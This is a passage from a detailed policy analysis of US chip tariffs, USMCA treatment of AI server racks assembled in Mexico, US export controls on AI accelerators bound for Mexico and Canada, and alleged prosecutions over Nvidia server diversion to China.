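The commerce secretary was to report to the president on trade negotiations by mid-April and on the market for data center chips by July 1, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. On August 27, Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the July report was still unpublished. The secretary may still have met the deadline, because the proclamation only requires him to send the report to the president.

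At about the same time, Politico reported details of a wider tariff. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed that the administration might also scrap the data center exemption. Companies could earn relief through their investments in US chipmaking, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. The Thai news agency InfoQuest, citing Politico, said the plan was at an early stage and could change considerably.

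In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was looking to issue a broad chip tariff, with an exemption for companies that commit to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In late October, the industry group CCIA still described the data center exemption as under review. By December 5, the president had not announced a second phase, so the January tariff and its exemptions remained in force.

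The president could decide quickly because the Commerce Department has already completed the investigation that Section 232 requires. Only a new proclamation and changes to the tariff schedule are still needed. Companies had one day's notice of the January tariff. Section 232 also allows further action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended in mid-July.

The biggest unknown is who would get the relief. Chipmakers such as TSMC and Micron are building the US chip factories, but contract manufacturers and cloud companies import most of the servers. If relief applied only to a chipmaker's own imports, the full tariff could apply to a rack from Foxconn despite TSMC's spending in Arizona. If TSMC could pass its relief on to customers, most Nvidia racks might enter tariff-free.

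### The November findings on excess capacity

On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had unreasonable policies that caused structural excess capacity, meaning factories able to make far more than the market would support. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer blamed subsidies, low wages and other government intervention, and proposed tariffs that cannot take effect before the January hearing.

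The proposed rates mostly follow existing trade deals, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Goods from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the European Union and Switzerland would face a 15% tariff, including any ordinary duty. The rate would be 18% for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Cambodia and Bangladesh, and 10% for Singapore. India's rate would be 17% if it concludes a trade deal and 25% otherwise.

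Imports from China would face a 20% tariff on top of the roughly 25% in duties left from Trump's first term. The rate would rise to 40% if the current trade truce, which expires on January 10, collapses. The rate for Vietnam would be 20% with a trade agreement and up to 35% without one. Both countries supply parts for the racks that Pegatron assembles in Mexico, but a US tariff would not apply to those parts when they enter Mexico.

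For AI hardware, the exclusions matter more than the rates. The list for Taiwan exempts servers, boards, chips and network equipment. Batteries and heat exchangers shipped separately would generally owe the duty, as would power supplies and fans. 羅 points out that USTR's report on Taiwan described the harm to the United States as especially evident in electronics, semiconductors and communications, yet most of Taiwan's main exports in those fields would be exempt.

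The proposal would slightly favor assembly outside the United States. Suppose a rack contains US$140,000 of Taiwanese power and cooling parts. A factory in Texas that imported them separately would owe US$21,000 at 15%, or US$35,000 at the alternative rate of 25%. A factory in Mexico or Taiwan could build the same parts into a rack and ship it to the United States without paying the new duty, though Mexico might charge its own duty on the parts. The difference is about 1% of the price of a US$3 million rack. It may be smaller in practice, because the July tariff probably covers some of these parts already and, according to *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs* (Stevenson, 2026), the new duties would not be added to certain other recent ones.

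Makers of power and cooling parts can still ask for a wider exemption. Taiwan's government said it was confident of keeping the terms of its trade deal, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*.

CCIA argues that a tariff against surplus production makes no sense for AI hardware, which is in short supply. USTR seems to accept part of this argument, because its exclusions include goods that are hard for US buyers to find elsewhere. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the tariffs would hurt US efforts to solve global excess capacity.

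### One rack under each tariff

The table applies these measures to a US$3 million Vera Rubin rack bound for a large US data center. The USMCA treats any server from Mexico as originating, so "not originating" here means that the importer made no valid claim under the treaty. That column would also apply if negotiators tightened the origin rule and the rack failed it. The amounts exclude fees and any separate duties on metals.

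| Tariff | Status in December 2026 | Mexico, originating | Mexico, not originating | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty | In force | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Section 232 chip tariff | In force | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Section 301, forced labor | In force | 0 | Probably 0; otherwise US$300,000 or more | Probably 0; otherwise US$300,000 to US$375,000 |
| Section 301, excess capacity | Proposed | No proposal for Mexico | No proposal for Mexico | 0 |
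| Section 232 second phase, if 25% | Threatened, with no official rate | US$750,000 | US$750,000 | US$750,000 |

The second-phase row assumes that the tariff covers servers, drops the data center exemption and, like the January tariff, gives no relief for USMCA goods. It also assumes that neither Nvidia nor the importer earns relief by investing in the United States.

If a rack assembled in Mexico does not qualify as originating under USMCA, customs could treat it as Taiwanese, as it did Pegatron's, and charge Taiwan's 12.5% tariff instead of Mexico's 10%. The excess-capacity tariff on Taiwan could also apply to a rack treated as Taiwanese if USTR removed servers from the list of exclusions. At 15%, that tariff would be US$450,000 per rack, unless USTR exempted USMCA goods as it did in July.

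If servers are exempt from the July duty, USMCA status currently saves their importers no extra tariff. It mainly protects them against future tariffs like those the United States imposed in 2025. It would not protect them against a second phase modeled on the January tariff, so Mexico would have no tariff advantage over Taiwan.

### Talks with Mexico

USTR has not yet issued a determination for Mexico or Norway, the other two countries in the excess-capacity investigation, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Mexico remains under investigation while it negotiates with the United States.

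Greer told CNBC in November that USTR was keeping to the rates in its trade deals because many of those deals helped to address excess capacity. This suggests that a country's trade deal may influence the tariffs it faces after the investigation, so Mexico has a good reason to settle first. Vietnam and India, which are still negotiating, each face a much higher rate without a deal than with one.

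By early December the United States and Mexico had not announced a deal, though Greer thought they might reach one at the G20 summit. The main question for server makers is whether Mexico can secure an exemption for USMCA goods from any excess-capacity tariff, as it did in July. Protection from a second phase of the chip tariff would be worth more to them, but Mexico's publicly known priorities have been cars and metals.

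### The case for a broader tariff

The administration argues that tariffs bring factories back to the United States, and that exemptions can meanwhile allow imports of the chips that US data centers need. The White House told Politico that its policies had already attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in chip investment, according to InfoQuest.

The timing only partly supports the argument. The January tariff itself can't have done much, because it exempts nearly everything that US companies buy. The threat of a broader tariff may well have contributed to TSMC's US$100 billion pledge in July, though TSMC was already building in Arizona before Trump's second term.

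Companies can also move server production to the United States when finished servers face no tariff. Wistron and Wiwynn opened server plants in Texas while competing racks from Mexico were probably entering duty-free.

### What a 25% tariff could cost

CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers for data centers would cost the United States about US$180 billion a year, or 0.56% of economic output, and threaten about 474,000 jobs. It treats the tariff as a 15.6% tax on data center construction, which implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the cost of a new facility. The tax would put about US$900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031.

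The estimate was half as large in June, at US$90 billion and 243,000 jobs. CCIA doubled it four months later after moving the period it covers to 2027–2031 and using a higher forecast of data center spending, on which the result depends heavily.

CCIA's estimate also depends heavily on how strongly companies would react to higher prices. US$900 billion is 15.6% of about US$5.8 trillion, so if planned spending is near that total, CCIA expects investment to fall roughly in line with the tax. The actual drop may be smaller. Buyers kept ordering more servers through 2025 and 2026 despite rising component prices, and a company that thinks it is in a race may pay the tariff and cut spending elsewhere. Most of the cost would then be tariff payments, which the government could spend or return, rather than lost data center construction.

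At the pace of the first half of 2026, the United States imports about US$286 billion of processing units a year, so a 25% tariff on them would come to roughly US$72 billion a year. The bill for 2027 could be much higher because imports are growing quickly. Chips and boards imported separately would add to it, and relief for companies that invest in the United States would reduce it.

CCIA has an interest in a high figure. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which buy very large numbers of servers. It wants the government to keep the data center exemption, remove the 100-megawatt condition and apply the same exemption to any Section 301 tariff.

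CSIS, which is outside the industry, estimates in *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* that a 100% tariff on all chips and the products that contain them would add about US$1.4 trillion to the cost of the AI buildout. CSIS doesn't expect a tariff that high. If the cost scales in proportion, a 25% tariff would add about US$350 billion. This can't confirm CCIA's number, which measures lost investment rather than added expense.

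### Would it move server assembly?

A broad tariff would give American server factories an advantage smaller than its rate, because they import most of their parts. If a US$3 million rack contains US$2.85 million of Asian components and is assembled in Mexico, a 25% tariff on the finished rack comes to US$750,000. A Texas factory importing the same components would pay US$712,500 if the tariff covered all of them. It would save US$37,500, or 1.25% of the price, which is less than the roughly 2% to 4% that paying US wages would have added in 2025.

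Tariff relief for imported chips would change the result. If chips make up 70% of the components' value and enter duty-free, the Texas factory would pay about US$214,000 in duty, more than half a million dollars less than the importer of the Mexican rack. Many manufacturers would move final assembly to save that much. They would still buy their chips from Asia, and the incentive to make chips in the United States would weaken unless the government limited the relief to companies that invest in chip factories.

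A tariff on chips as well as servers would put more pressure on chipmakers and their customers to produce in Arizona, but it would take effect before plants there can package accelerators. GPUs that TSMC makes in Phoenix would still be packaged in Taiwan and imported back into the United States. If the second phase covered packaged accelerators and gave no credit for the American die, importers would owe the tariff on these GPUs too.

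## US export controls on chips sent to Mexico and Canada

A company can usually send Nvidia's newest accelerators to a server factory in Mexico or a data center in Canada without a US export license. But the chips remain under US jurisdiction after they arrive, and their owner may need a license to send them to a third country or transfer them to a company with a Chinese parent. The US government rewrote these rules on November 19, 2026, so some legal advice from earlier in 2026 is out of date.

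### How BIS decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks at four things: the item, its destination, the end user and the end use.

An exporter first finds the item's code on the Commerce Control List. For most goods, the exporter then uses that code with the Bureau of Industry and Security's country chart to check the destination. For advanced chips, the regulations name the countries and country groups directly. Separate rules from the Bureau may require a license because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it, even if the destination alone does not require one.

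Entry 3A090 on the US Commerce Control List covers AI accelerators, and 4A090 covers computers and boards that contain them. Products that also encrypt data can fall under other codes, such as 5A992.z, but the same advanced-chip controls apply. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory shipped by itself. This memory needs a license only for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, so South Korean companies can still ship it to Taiwan for packaging.

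The strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, covers a data center chip that meets either of these tests:

- total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the measure in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using many small, efficient chips. For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have the same combined nominal computing power as one chip at the 4,800 threshold. Under the density test, BIS controls each of the three if its die area is about 270 square millimeters or less.

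### Scoring two Nvidia chips

The table shows TPP and performance density for the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell GPU, calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. Nvidia does not give an exact die size for the B200, so its density is approximate.

| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| TPP (trillions of operations × 16 bits) | About 15,800 | 36,000 |
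| Logic die area | 814 mm² | About 1,600 mm², over two dies |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | About 19 | About 22 |

Both chips pass the 4,800 threshold easily, so the density test makes no difference to them. It matters for smaller data center chips.

TPP is based on a chip's speed at ordinary, "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia's data sheets often list speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. These are twice the dense speeds, and using them would wrongly give the H200 a TPP of nearly 32,000, too high for the special policy on sales to China that BIS wrote with this chip in mind.

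### The limit Mexico nearly had

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Mexico was about to face a national limit on these chips, while Canada was in a small group of close allies for which BIS would presume approval, with no limit on quantity.

Mexico was in the large middle group. In June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still limited each country in that group to 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of applications up to that total and deny those above it. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have its limit raised to at most double.

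The limit is about 22,000 B200s, or roughly 300 racks with 72 GPUs each. Mexico exports that many racks in less than three days, assuming each costs US$3 million. The rule would probably have done little harm to the factories, though, because only licensed chips counted toward the limit, and its License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) let eligible companies send chips abroad for production without a license. The limit was a much bigger risk for companies that wanted to build large data centers in Mexico.

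Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months. An exporter who read only the regulations during that time would have concluded that every accelerator sent to Mexico or Canada needed a license.

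### What applies now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, November 19, while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027.

The new rule restores license requirements for countries in groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips to unauthorized users.

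The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* does not list Mexico or Canada in any D group. It lists Canada in five of the six A groups, which consist mostly of members of international control agreements and other US partners, and Mexico in four. Exporters therefore do not need a license for AI accelerators solely because the chips are going to Mexico or Canada.

Mexico and Canada now have the same status for AI accelerators, although they would have had different statuses under the Diffusion Rule. Canada gets better treatment for some other goods, since one general license requirement in the same regulations exempts Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom but not Mexico.

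### From Taiwan straight to Mexico

A GPU that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan can reach Ciudad Juárez without entering the United States. US export controls still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign goods made with US technology.

For AI chips, the rule has two main conditions. The chip must be on the control list, for example under 3A090. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where a major piece of equipment is such a product. Leading accelerators meet the second condition because TSMC uses American chipmaking machines and chip designers use American software.

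Until 2025, the rule covered only shipments to certain countries and to companies headquartered in China. A GPU sent from Taiwan to an ordinary Mexican buyer could therefore stay outside US jurisdiction until someone tried to send it to one of those destinations. The Diffusion Rule extended US jurisdiction to every destination. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November but kept this worldwide reach and the manufacturing exception.

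US jurisdiction requires a Foxconn plant in Jalisco to keep records, check customers and get approval before some onward shipments, but it does not by itself mean that a company needs a license. The obligations still apply after the factory builds the chip into a server, so a buyer in a third country can't avoid them on the grounds that the server was made in Mexico.

*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data center accelerators unless they can show otherwise. BIS's November rule also leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a license requirement. Mexico is not one of those countries, so the change should not affect designers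 at Kutsari, Mexico's planned national chip design center, unless they work for a company with a Chinese parent.

### Where a rack from Ciudad Juárez can go

The table shows the main outcomes for a Blackwell rack that a Taiwanese contract manufacturer assembles in Ciudad Juárez. These outcomes apply if no one involved is on a US restricted-party list.

| Destination | US export license? | Reason |
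|---|---|---|
| Data center in Texas | No | The rack is entering the United States |
| Data center in Canada | Usually not | BIS has no destination requirement for Canada |
| US company's data center in Brazil | No, but the exporter must report | BIS excludes companies with US headquarters |
| Brazilian company's data center in Brazil | Yes | BIS considers diversion a high risk there |
| Any data center in China | Yes, with denial likely | China is under a US arms embargo |
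| Chinese-owned data center in Mexico | Yes, with denial likely | The owner's parent has its headquarters in China |

The usual trip, to Texas, does not count as a re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another.

Whether a shipment to a third country needs a license can depend on the buyer. Microsoft could receive the rack in São Paulo without a license if the exporter met the reporting conditions, but a Brazilian cloud company in the same city would have to wait for BIS to approve one. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries that BIS added in November.

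Selling a server rack already in Mexico to a Chinese-owned data center there requires a license, even though the rack stays in the country. Under the regulations, this is an in-country transfer, which means a change of user or use within one foreign country. Before the November rule, BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, and it announced no change to that policy in its summary of the new rule.

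The same Chinese company could install the rack in its own data center in Texas without an export license, because the headquarters requirement applies only outside the United States, though other US laws might prevent the sale. Export controls limit where hardware goes, and US authorities can inspect or seize a Chinese company's equipment more easily in Texas than in Mexico.

### Buyers with headquarters in China

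BIS first required licenses for chip exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China in November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system in May 2025, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a license is necessary if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer operates. In June, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that this requirement applies to servers as well as chips.

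Reuters described the guidance as closing a potential loophole, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), while BIS called it a clarification of a requirement that had never lapsed. If BIS is right, a company that shipped accelerators to a Chinese subsidiary in Mexico without a license during the year of confusion broke the law, even if it sincerely believed the requirement was gone. The guidance refers companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, but it allows genuine data center operators who otherwise follow the rules to keep using chips they already have until further notice.

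The headquarters test could, for example, affect Lenovo's server factory in Mexico, because Lenovo's parent is based in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China. If BIS considers Hong Kong to be Lenovo's headquarters, the factory needs a license to receive Blackwell GPUs, even if every server it builds goes to an American customer. Lenovo may already have one, but BIS does not publish individual licenses.

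The Taiwanese manufacturers mostly pass the test, even though many also have factories in China. Foxconn is more complicated because its server subsidiary, Foxconn Industrial Internet, is based in Shenzhen, while the ultimate parent, Hon Hai, is in Taiwan. Read literally, the test would let a Mexican company owned by the Shenzhen subsidiary receive the chips, because that company is in Mexico and its ultimate parent is Taiwanese. If the Shenzhen subsidiary bought the chips itself, the exporter would need a license.

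Alibaba Cloud opened data centers in Mexico in 2025. Because its parent is based in Hangzhou, China, a supplier would need a license to sell it even one controlled server for those data centers. Huawei also sells cloud services in Mexico, and it faces additional restrictions because it is on the Entity List, a US government list of companies subject to special license requirements.

The test depends on where a company is headquartered, and the guidance does not mention Chinese share ownership. A Mexican company with a large Chinese minority shareholder might pass. An exporter would still have to ask who the chips were really for, because knowledge of a violation includes awareness of a high probability that one will occur.

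### Renting computing power instead

A Chinese company that can't buy accelerators for a data center in Mexico might rent them from someone else. For years, US export rules allowed this. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed that decision in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

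The November rule narrows that freedom by requiring a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center that it knows will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

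Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s, so five 72-GPU racks of B200s would exceed it. An installation of that size is small for a leading AI company but large enough for a business to run existing models for its customers.

A data center owner can't avoid the limit by splitting the machines between sites that work as one. Three racks in Querétaro, Mexico, and two in São Paulo would count together if the operator networked them to share work and data. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies to a change of use after delivery. If a Mexican operator bought ten racks for a local bank and later rented them all to a Chinese AI company, it would need a license even though the racks had not moved.

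BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is less strict than its presumption against sales to Chinese-owned data centers. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. Data centers that already provide more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue.

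These rules are stricter on buying than on renting. A Chinese cloud company would need permission to install one Blackwell server in its own building in Mexico, but could rent the equivalent of four racks from a Mexican operator without triggering the new control. BIS may think small amounts of rented computing power are not worth the paperwork. A rented server is also easier to cut off, since the operator can close the customer's account.

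### Why the H200 has to pass through the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security has tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad but relaxed them for some older chips sold in China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips that are equivalent or less advanced.

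A chip can qualify only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, and the B200 fails both.

The exporter also has to meet conditions on supply and security, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out in detail:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
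- Sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau total no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer checks its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent US laboratory tests the chips in the United States before each shipment.

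The supply cap could allow large sales. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could apply to send as many as 100,000 to China and Macau.

H200s made in Taiwan enter the United States for the laboratory test on their way to China, so the 25% Section 232 tariff applies to them. President Trump had earlier said that the government would receive 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

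The 25% tariff may not bring in exactly 25% of sales revenue, because customs charges it on the import value. If a company imported an H200 module at US$24,000 and sold it to a Chinese customer for US$30,000, the duty would be US$6,000, or 20% of the sale price.

The tariff covers fewer chips than the export policy, although Morgan Lewis describes the two as having the same performance thresholds. The H100 has the same TPP as its successor, the H200, but slower memory, at 3,350 gigabytes per second. It meets the limits for case-by-case review, but its memory is too slow for the tariff's lower band. An exporter could therefore apply to send H100s to China by the same route without owing the 25% tariff.

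Factories in Mexico have little to gain from the policy. BIS still presumes it will deny license applications for shipments from third countries to China, so a Mexican factory could not send H200 servers there directly. It would have to send them through the United States, where the tariff would apply to the whole server, including its power supplies and metalwork, so sending the accelerator modules alone would be cheaper.

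Chinese companies in Mexico can't use the policy either, because it covers only end users in China and Macau. BIS might approve a sale of H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou, but an application to send the same chips to Alibaba's data center in Mexico would face a presumption of denial. The US government may prefer sales it can license, test and tax directly over sales through foreign subsidiaries, but the result is odd if the main aim is to keep computing power out of China.

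### Canada's and Mexico's own controls

Canada and Mexico both require permits for some exports of sensitive technology. They belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree on a common list of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. The list includes some high-performance computers, rated by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. Most AI work does not need the precision that scientific simulations do, so the rating is a poor guide to how useful a server is for AI.

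The TPP thresholds are a US measure. A general statement in the June 2026 eCFR text of the regulations describes the group of controls that includes those on AI chips as "maintained only by the United States". Exporting a server from Mexico or Canada can therefore be legal under local law and still violate US law.

Canada's system is closer to the American one. In 2024 it added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to its control list, but not a TPP threshold for accelerators. Canada also requires a permit to export US-origin goods, though a general permit covers most destinations. The requirement excludes goods substantially changed outside the United States, so it probably doesn't apply to a GPU made in Taiwan.

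Mexico's economy ministry has required export permits for listed goods with both civilian and military uses since 2011, and Mexico joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2012. For AI accelerators, the main safeguard is still US law, which manufacturers apply themselves at their plants outside the United States. Foxconn and Wistron have a strong reason to comply, because losing access to Nvidia's chips would cost them far more than they could earn from any single sale, but a small reseller may have less to lose.

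The US government wants closer alignment with Mexico and Canada on economic security, but negotiators in the USMCA review have disclosed far more about tariffs and origin rules than about export licenses.

The November rule gives Washington another way to press for cooperation. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five that now need licenses, after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, among other measures. Mexico sells nearly all its servers to the United States, so import restrictions would be a more serious threat to it than being added to the list.

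A license requirement for chip exports to Mexico might not stop much server assembly. The factories could probably use the manufacturing exception for the chips they receive, and most of their finished racks go to the United States. The requirement would mainly affect Mexican companies and universities that want their own accelerators. They would have to wait for a license, while American cloud companies in Mexico could continue without one.

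## Diversion of AI servers and how it is policed

Exporters can usually send accelerators to Mexico without a license, so US control over the hardware depends on knowing where it goes next. Assembly in Mexico probably makes finished racks easier to track, since most go to a few large US customers. It helps less with tracking boards and accelerators that leave a factory separately. It also moves more of the supply chain to a country where US inspectors need the local government's cooperation.

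### Diversion is not tariff avoidance

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or country it was not licensed for. Press reports and officials often discuss it alongside the routing of Chinese goods through Mexico to avoid US tariffs, and the word "transshipment" can refer to either.

| | Diversion | Tariff avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Accelerators and servers under US export control | Chinese goods of any kind |
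| Usual direction | Toward China | From China to the United States |
| US law | Export controls | Customs and tariff law |
| Main US agency | BIS | Customs and Border Protection |
| Can it be legal? | No | Yes, if the goods truly meet the origin rule |

A rack with Chinese fans shipped from Ciudad Juárez to Texas might raise a tariff question, but not an export-control one. Selling a Blackwell rack without a license to a Chinese-owned data center in Querétaro would be diversion, even though no US tariff would apply. Mexico's imports of Chinese parts are therefore not evidence that accelerators are being diverted to China, and stricter origin rules would not stop such diversion.

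### The 6% that goes elsewhere

S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the United States took 93.9% of Mexico's computer server exports in the 12 months to June. If the share was the same in the first half of 2026, about US$5.1 billion of equipment went to other countries in those six months. That equals the value of 1,700 racks at US$3 million each, though some of the equipment was probably ordinary computers.

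S&P does not name the other destinations. Canada is presumably one, since Nvidia has reportedly imported Mexican servers for its operations there. The share going elsewhere seems to be shrinking. It was 8.3% in 2025 (US$7.1 billion of US$85.4 billion), according to Mexican trade data.

These totals don't look unusual, but they would hide most diversion. Clearer signs would be a country with few data centers suddenly buying expensive servers, or Mexican exports that never appear in the destination's import records. The 94% is only partly reassuring, because a server that reaches Texas can be re-exported. In the largest US diversion case, many of the servers were assembled in the United States.

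### What US prosecutors allege

By the start of December 2026, US prosecutors had charged 14 people in five cases over Nvidia hardware bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Most of the charges are still unproven.

The largest case, in Manhattan, involves servers from the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* puts one Southeast Asian company's purchases at about US$2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least US$510 million of servers went on to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Press reports often give US$2.5 billion as the amount diverted, but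 the department does not say that everything the company bought reached China.

The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. On December 8, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a Chinese executive accused of acting partly for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

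The other four cases are smaller:

- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending 400 A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).
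- In Texas, a company owner pleaded guilty in a case over at least US$160 million of H100s and H200s that the group exported or tried to export. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) also announced charges against two other men.
- In March 2026, prosecutors accused two US citizens and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.
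- In California, agents arrested the owner of a computer company in October 2026 over more than US$300 million of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, had entered China, EconoTimes reports.

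The US cases add up to nearly US$1 billion of completed or attempted diversion, counting only the US$510 million in the Manhattan case. That is less than 1% of the value of the processing units that the United States imported in the first half of 2026, but it is still a lot of computing power. One order in the California case was for 27 servers at a total of about US$7.6 million (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). At that price, US$510 million buys about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 GPUs if each server holds eight. If those GPUs were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 230 million, 19 times the amount that a Chinese company can now rent abroad before the supplier needs a license.

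The Manhattan case also shows weaknesses in company checks. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but Nvidia did not add Megaspeed to its own no-sell list until June, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). That August, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the Southeast Asian buyer's site, although prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China. Counting servers is a poor check unless the inspector also confirms that each machine works and is the one the company sold.

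### Why the absence of Mexico proves little

Prosecutors have not publicly described Mexico or Canada as a transit country in these cases. This is only weak evidence that no diversion happens there, because investigations take years. The California indictment came in September 2026 for conduct in 2023 and 2024, so a Mexican scheme that began this year might not become public until 2028.

When most of the alleged shipments took place, sellers could send accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a license. Since November 2026 they have needed one for most buyers without a US headquarters. Shipments to Mexico have no such requirement, so smugglers may find Mexico more attractive than before.

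There are better reasons to think that diversion from Mexican factories would be difficult. The publicly described cases mostly involve individual servers and loose accelerators, which fit into ordinary warehouses. A modern rack is far heavier and needs liquid cooling, and its buyer usually has a building ready for it. A large scheme could also show up in trade data. The Southeast Asian company in the Manhattan case bought about US$1.25 billion of servers a year, which would be more than a sixth of Mexico's 2025 exports under the computer heading to countries other than the United States.

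Mexican factories handle separate trays and boards too, however, and a few hundred missing accelerators would not be visible in any national total.

### Checks between factory and data center

The first check is the seller's review of its customer. Nvidia told CRN that the buyers in the Thailand case failed its review and "did not receive GPUs from us". That may well be true, but Nvidia's hardware also reaches buyers through server makers, distributors and resellers, each with its own standards. A contract manufacturer in Mexico can review its customer more easily when it builds for Microsoft or Amazon. It needs to be more careful with canceled orders, returned machines and spare parts, which may go to a company it doesn't know.

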